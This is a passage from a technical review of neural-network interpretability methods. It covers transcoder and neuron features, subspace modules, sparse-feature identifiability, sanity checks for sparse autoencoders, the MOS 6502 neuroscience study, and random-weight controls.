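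Neuron features were a minority of each dictionary. They were rare in early layers but accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, this share rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest.

Neuron features were also the most reproducible. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With dictionaries of 32,000 features, about 9,800 features reappeared in the second run, and 78% of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 reappeared, and about half were neuron features. That total is close to 20,480, the number of units in the layer when each unit is counted once per sign. Neuron features also contributed most to reproducing how the layer responds to small changes in its input. In one type of transcoder, many of the other features had stayed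 close to their random starting directions.

The transcoders were better at reconstructing the layer's output and much better at detecting specific two-word phrases. For 76% of the 1,500 phrases tested, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for units. A typical neuron feature also fired only about a third as often as its unit, so it may respond to one of the unit's meanings while sharing its direction. At their highest activations, units were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but the units' meanings became more mixed when the samples included weaker activations.

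The evidence therefore suggests that units are a reasonable basis for describing strong activations in the late MLP layers of the models tested, which were ordinary dense models of up to 27 billion parameters. A dictionary may still reveal more about early layers, weak activations and very specific features. Neither result justifies using units to describe the residual stream.

### Modules that no set of units forms

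The same problem applies to functional subgroups, because a module may occupy a subspace (a set of directions) without having any units of its own. The tanh networks of Saha and colleagues are a possible example, since silencing the apparent specialists for two tasks produced no double dissociation. They scored double dissociation as the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of the two unintended losses, with a minimum of zero.

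To look for modules in other directions, the researchers trained a map that describes the network's activity along new axes and divides it into three blocks: one for each task and one for everything else. They trained the map so that a linear readout could perform each task from that task's block alone. They then ran the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step and converted the activity back to the original units.

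| Allowed change of axes | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| None: groups chosen by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search over other ways to group the tanh units reached a score of only 0.08, so the low score for units was not simply due to a poor grouping. The tanh network did have partly separate modules, but they consisted of directions that combine units, so clustering the units or plotting a histogram of correlations would have missed them.

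A flexible map might create a dissociation unrelated to the network's organization, especially because each more flexible search started from the result of a stricter one and kept the best map it found. The controls are evidence against this. In ten other tanh networks, trained to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, general linear maps scored 0.26 on average. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled targets scored 0.01. For pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, even the best map scored no more than about 0.05. Rotations did not separate motion from colour either, so the two subspaces were not at right angles.

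Some directions in the motion and colour networks also carried decodable information but contributed little to accuracy. A single direction predicted motion strength well (R² = 0.77), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a 15-dimensional subspace from the learned map lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%.

The study reports similar separations between content and style in image models and between grammar and meaning in language models, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers tested only whether each subspace could retrieve matching examples. They did not remove a subspace and check the model's behaviour, so whether the models use content and style separately remains untested. In one image model, Swin-Base, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as those in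 the content subspace. The ratio was 7 with a rotation and 1.1 when the map could only sort the units into groups. Shuffled labels gave ratios near 1, so the separation reflects real structure in the activity.

### When the original sources can be identified

When many axes describe the same activity, correlations cannot show which ones the network's features follow, but sparseness sometimes can. In the example with two sources that are each active on 10% of examples, 81% of the points on a graph of the two units lie at the origin. Another 18% have only one active source and lie on two straight lines, which show the directions of the sources. The remaining 1% are scattered elsewhere. If the sources had bell-shaped distributions with equal variances, the points would form a round cloud, and no method could recover the original directions from the activity alone.

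In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) extend this reasoning to classifiers trained on labels that depend on hidden properties of the input. They prove that if the layer has at least as many units as the labels have relevant dimensions, the part of an optimal network's activity that affects its answers is a linear mixture of those properties. If the layer has fewer units, the best code is generally nonlinear, and the properties can't be recovered in this linear form.

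Recovering individual properties from the mixture requires one of two sets of additional conditions. The first set is non-negative properties and activations, exactly as many units as properties, and training that keeps total activity low. It leads to a code with one property per unit. The second set is that each input has only a few active properties and that no two such combinations produce the same activity. A sparse search can then recover all the properties even if they outnumber the units. On artificial data, sparse dictionary learning without labels matched the true properties well when one was active at a time (average correlation about 0.86), but did worse as more became active.

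These theorems assume that training finds the best possible solution and that the data come from such sources. Other results are also mixed. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features can be identified even when they outnumber dimensions, if each example contains only a limited number of them and some further conditions hold. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies what autoencoders themselves recover from a mixture of known sparse features. Shi and colleagues report that the autoencoders' solutions match the true features only when those features are extremely sparse.

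Even a correct dictionary may not determine which features are active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that, with some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features for the same inputs. They also give conditions under which separate training runs should nearly agree on both the dictionary and the active features. The reconstruction must be accurate, the data must be plentiful, and the features in the observed combinations must point in sufficiently different directions. Features must also occur in varied combinations, because two features that always appear together cannot be told apart.

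A transcoder feature that disappears when training starts from different random weights is poor evidence of something in the network. The network may still have sparse features other than its units that the training method was unable to identify. As with clusters, agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient to show that a feature is in the network, because two runs can share the same bias.

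Zhou and Klindt also tested a prediction on real networks, where the true properties are unknown. If training recovers the same properties across systems, units that are easy to interpret should have closer counterparts in other systems. This held for all 12 comparisons between four image models, and more weakly between language models. In recordings from two macaques, the relationship was positive in both directions (correlations of 0.16 and 0.14), but neither correlation was statistically significant.

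## Do the measurements give the right answer when the code is already known?

Nobody knows the true code of most trained networks, so a method can give a wrong answer without anyone noticing. Researchers can test their methods on systems whose organization they know, such as a computer chip or a network with deliberately copied units. They can also apply a method to a network that has learned nothing. If the result looks the same as in a trained network, it is not evidence of learning.

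### Planted copies

*Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* uses planted copies to test a method for choosing which units to keep in a layer. A small network, the teacher, has two hidden units. A larger network, the student, has five copies of each, for a total of ten. The method should keep one copy of each teacher unit without using any information about the teacher.

The method reduces every activation to its sign, so each input produces a pattern of pluses and minuses. Discarding some units makes several full patterns look the same. The method spreads the total frequency of each such group evenly over its members and compares the result with the actual frequencies. The difference is the mapping entropy:

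S = Σ p × log(p/p̄)

Here p is the actual frequency of a full pattern, p̄ is its frequency after the even spreading, and the sum runs over all full patterns. If two patterns with frequencies of 0.3 and 0.1 become indistinguishable, p̄ is 0.2 for both, and together they add about 0.08 bits to the sum. For each number of units, the method keeps the set with the lowest S.

With perfect copies, the method kept one copy of each teacher unit, both in the ten-unit student and in a 25-unit student with a five-unit teacher. Small differences between the copies were enough to prevent this. The study measures mismatch from 0 for an exact copy to 1 for a unit unrelated to its teacher unit. At a mismatch of about 0.1, the best pair in the ten-unit student was two copies of the same teacher unit. Students that learned from the teacher's answers, instead of receiving copies, ended at a mismatch of about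 0.04. In these students, the smallest selections that covered all the teacher's units equally contained four of the ten units and 15 of the 25.

The study reasonably interprets the extra units as a measure of how much the copies still differ. But an ordinary correlation matrix would have shown more clearly which units are copies. At a mismatch of 0.04, the total inputs of two copies correlate at about 0.998, while those of units from different groups correlate at about 0.

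The success with perfect copies is also weaker evidence than it seems. The inputs are symmetric, so the four sign patterns that occur in the ten-unit student should be equally common. Spreading their frequencies evenly then changes nothing, whichever units the method keeps, so every selection would score zero with unlimited examples. The right selection probably scores best only because the frequencies differ slightly in a finite sample. Likewise, in the bit code (b), keeping only B1 gives a mapping entropy of zero, although it loses two of the three bits.

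### Two groups that can each do the task

The same study trained a network with 30 hidden units to distinguish two kinds of random pattern, one smoother than the other. Earlier research had shown that the units of such networks split into two types. In this network, 15 units had weights concentrated on a small part of the input, and the other 15 had weights that alternated in sign across the whole input.

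Either group alone could separate the two kinds of pattern, but only after the researchers adjusted the bias of the output unit. Without that adjustment, accuracy would have been close to 50%, because removing units shifted all the outputs to one side of the decision threshold. Removing units without adjusting the bias would have made both groups look necessary, even though either was sufficient.

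The selections with the lowest mapping entropy came almost entirely from one group. Early in training, this was the group with concentrated weights, but later it was the other group for selections of about ten or more units. With only 8 or 12 units kept, the selected sets classified patterns more accurately than most random sets of the same size. With 22 units there was almost no difference. The results were similar for a network that told handwritten 1s from 7s. The study compared the method only with random selection, so it doesn't show whether mapping entropy is better than simpler ways of avoiding copies.

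### Planted features

This test is harder for sparse autoencoders, because they must find directions, not just choose among units. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 planted features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, all with the correct number of features and sparsity.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds of dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features; one of them closely matched only three of the 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each example, found 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them. When some features were far more common than others, as seems typical of language models, TopK found 43% of them and the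 others found 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, and nearly all the features they found were among the most common. An accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains the features that produced the activity.

The scores that researchers use to compare autoencoders need testing too. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced larger artificial data sets in which features can be correlated or occur only together with others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six common scores on this data and on autoencoders for a real language model. Two of the scores could fall as an autoencoder trained, which would imply that training made it worse. At some settings, one of these two was higher for autoencoders further from the planted features. The most reliable score came from probes that read concepts from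 a few features at a time, when run on 113 data sets instead of the usual five.

### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

Planted codes are usually simple. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose a more complicated system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in early home computers. It reads an instruction, decodes it and carries it out with an arithmetic unit and small memory stores called registers. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip.

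| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering the wiring | Transistors that store a state, invert a signal or connect registers to the data bus | How these groups work together to carry out instructions |
| Lesions of single transistors | 1,560 that all three games need, 200 that two need and 186 that only one needs | What the transistors do, such as forming part of an adder |
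| Tuning to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few strongly tuned transistors | That the five examples shown have no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Correlations between pairs | Very weak correlations for most pairs | Strong coordination across the whole group |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms resembling those in brains | That the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
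| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator | The accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Reduction to six dimensions | Signals for the clock and for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes information |

The clustering result comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), which analysed the part of the chip containing three registers. It was one of the more successful results because engineers recognized the groups. All the transistors are physically the same type, so the method had detected differences in their roles.

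To measure correlations, Jonas and Kording chose 64 transistors that switched on about as often as the average and recorded them for the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. A shuffle test showed that the transistors were not independent, because the number switching on together was very different from what independent transistors would produce. The correlations between pairs alone would have suggested that they were independent. Schneidman and colleagues had found the same mismatch between pairs and the whole group in the retina. In the chip, one plausible source of the mismatch is the clock that times every operation.

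Some lesions stopped only one game, which resembles a double dissociation between games, but no transistor is specialized for running Donkey Kong. Presumably one game used an operation while starting up that the others did not. It is also unclear whether the 1,565 transistors whose loss had no effect had backups or were not needed to draw the first frame, which was all the test required.

### Replies to the chip study

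Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some neuroscientists said they had thought of the same idea years before, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador agreed that it was unclear whether current methods could ever reveal how the brain computes. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", arguing that brains vary in their responses, have far more redundancy than a chip, change as they learn and do not separate software from hardware.

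These objections apply only partly to artificial networks. A typical network with fixed weights resembles the chip because it gives the same response to the same input every time. But it has learned its organization and can often lose units without failing, which makes it more like a brain. The lesion counts are therefore a poor guide to what ablation would find in a network. The correlation result is more relevant, because many weak correlations can add up in any large system.

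Jonas told Science News that such experiments are still useful on brains, but that researchers need testable theories, not just large data sets. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also argues that the chip study lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs. The results fit this view, because the methods found signals and groups that an engineer could recognize, but someone without an engineer's knowledge would not have known which findings mattered.

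*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes artificial networks as a better testing ground, because they resemble brains more closely and researchers can still observe and manipulate every unit. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) tests lesioning on a small network that plays an arcade game. Removing one element at a time gave biased estimates of each element's contribution, and removing several together revealed effects that single lesions had missed.

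One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a unit's contribution over many combinations of silenced units. In the duplicate code (c), an ideal reader loses no information when C1 alone is removed, but C1 and C2 each have a Shapley value of half a bit for the first bit of the label. Dixit (2025), in *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units*, applied this approach to networks as large as Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts language model.

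### Networks with the learning removed

A different kind of control keeps a network's design but removes what it has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions that had random weights. They scored each feature by having a language model describe it from example texts and then use the description to judge which words activated it.

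In the larger models, trained and random versions had similar scores. Both scored far above a control in which random noise replaced each word's representation, and the control scored close to chance. Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores did separate trained from random one-layer networks, and Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smaller models.

One possible reason is that text is already sparse, because most words are rare, and random layers may preserve that sparseness. Random layers may also create some sparseness themselves. Heap and colleagues found support for both explanations in small artificial examples but could not say which matters more in language models.

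Trained and random models did differ on one measurement, how widely a feature's strongest activations spread across different tokens (words or pieces of words). This spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models, so most of the random models' features responded to one or a few tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a high average score is not evidence of learned features, though trained models may still have them.

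Korznikov and colleagues applied the same idea to the autoencoder instead of the language model. Keeping parts of it at or near random values lowered its interpretability score only from 0.90 to 0.87.

In deep spiking networks, *Rare Events, Real Signals* shuffled the weights within each layer, which kept the weight values but destroyed their arrangement. In the trained network, a neuron's chance of firing rose steeply once enough of its correlated partners in the previous layer fired together. This steep rise disappeared after the shuffle, even though the distribution of pairwise correlations and the share of significant pairs stayed largely the same in the early and middle layers. The deepest layers no longer formed coherent groups.

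The shuffle shows that a network with no learned arrangement can produce a similar histogram of correlations. It is weaker evidence about the groups, because shuffling also silenced most of the neurons, and a layer that hardly fires cannot form many groups. About 90% of neurons were active in the trained network, but fewer than 40% were active after shuffling, and in some layers fewer than 10%. Adjusting the firing thresholds to restore normal activity would help separate the effect of losing the learned arrangement from the effect of lower activity.

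Each control therefore rules out a different explanation:

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes | What a surviving result cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding each neuron's recording along the sequence of images | Each neuron's firing rate and pattern | The timing between neurons | A real link between neurons |
| Shuffled weights in each layer | The design, the input and all the weight values | The arrangement of the weights | That the learned arrangement matters |
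| New random weights of similar size | The design and the input | Everything learned except the scale of the weights | That training produced the result |
| New random weights, but trained word representations | The design and what the network learned about single words | What the other layers learned | Learning beyond single words |
| Noise in place of words | The trained weights | The identity of each word | That the result depends on the text |
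| Random directions in the autoencoder | The trained network | The search for feature directions | That the autoencoder found the right directions |

### Testing the claim on one layer

Suppose a trained layer has 1,000 units, and a researcher records their activations on 2,000 examples. About half the units are active on each example. The mean absolute correlation between units is 0.02, the same as after shuffling each unit's activations across examples. Clustering finds groups of three to eight units, but the groups found in one half of the examples are mostly different from those found in the other half. The researcher concludes that the layer uses a distributed code with weak redundancy.

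That may be right, but rounding has hidden some of the evidence. Chance alone would give a mean of 0.0178. The mean would be 0.0196 if every pair had a true correlation of 0.01, or if the true correlations scattered around zero with a typical size of 0.01. Both values round to 0.02, but an average over half a million pairs is precise enough to distinguish them.

At least five other explanations fit the researcher's results:

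| Rival explanation | Measurement that separates it from the claim | Result if the rival is right | Result if the claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parity-like code | Count the different on-off patterns, and predict each unit from the others with a nonlinear model | About 880 patterns in 2,000 examples, if the units are parities of 10 bits, and near-perfect prediction | 2,000 different patterns and poor prediction |
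| One weak shared fluctuation | Largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix | Above 10, if every pair correlates at 0.01 | Below 3, as for unrelated units |
| Rotated sparse features | Train sparse dictionaries from different random starts, and on random data with the same covariance | Many of the same rarely active directions return, but not in the random data | No more agreement than in the random data |
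| Too few or too narrow examples | Repeat the measurements on 200,000 examples of many kinds | The mean correlation levels off, for example near 0.01, and clusters start to reappear | The mean falls to about 0.002, and clusters still do not reappear |
| An untrained layer | Repeat the measurements with random weights of similar size | The results stay the same | Some results change with training |

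Clustering cannot detect a parity-like code because its units have no pairwise correlations, even though many of them are replaceable. Counting patterns works only if the layer carries little else, because any other variation would make every pattern different. Nonlinear prediction is more general but can easily fail, since parities are hard to learn from examples. A failed prediction is therefore weak evidence against redundancy unless the same model succeeds on a planted parity code of the same size.

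**One weak shared fluctuation** barely changes the mean absolute correlation, but it makes the variance of the average over all units 11 times as large as it would be for independent units. The largest eigenvalue is a safer test than this variance because it also detects a fluctuation that raises some units and lowers others.

If the layer's features are sparse but rotated relative to its units, the claim would be true of the units but misleading about the layer, because measurements of single units depend on the choice of axes. The dictionary test needs far more than the researcher's 2,000 examples, since a feature active on 0.1% of them would appear only about twice.

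Using too few examples can hide real correlations of 0.01 behind chance correlations that are typically more than twice as large. It also biases estimates of the number of dimensions. Adding more examples of the same kind solves both problems, but it does not help if the examples cover too narrow a range, such as pictures from only one class.

An untrained layer may have a distributed code with little similarity between its units. With 10,000 independent inputs and random weights, the weighted input sums of two units typically correlate at only about 0.01. Describing the layer this way would then be accurate, but it would not show what the network learned.

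More than one of these explanations can apply to the same layer, so the other tests are still worth running after one explanation finds support. Even if none of the five explanations holds, the units may still share a lot of information about a particular target, such as the digit in an image. None of these tests measures that shared information.
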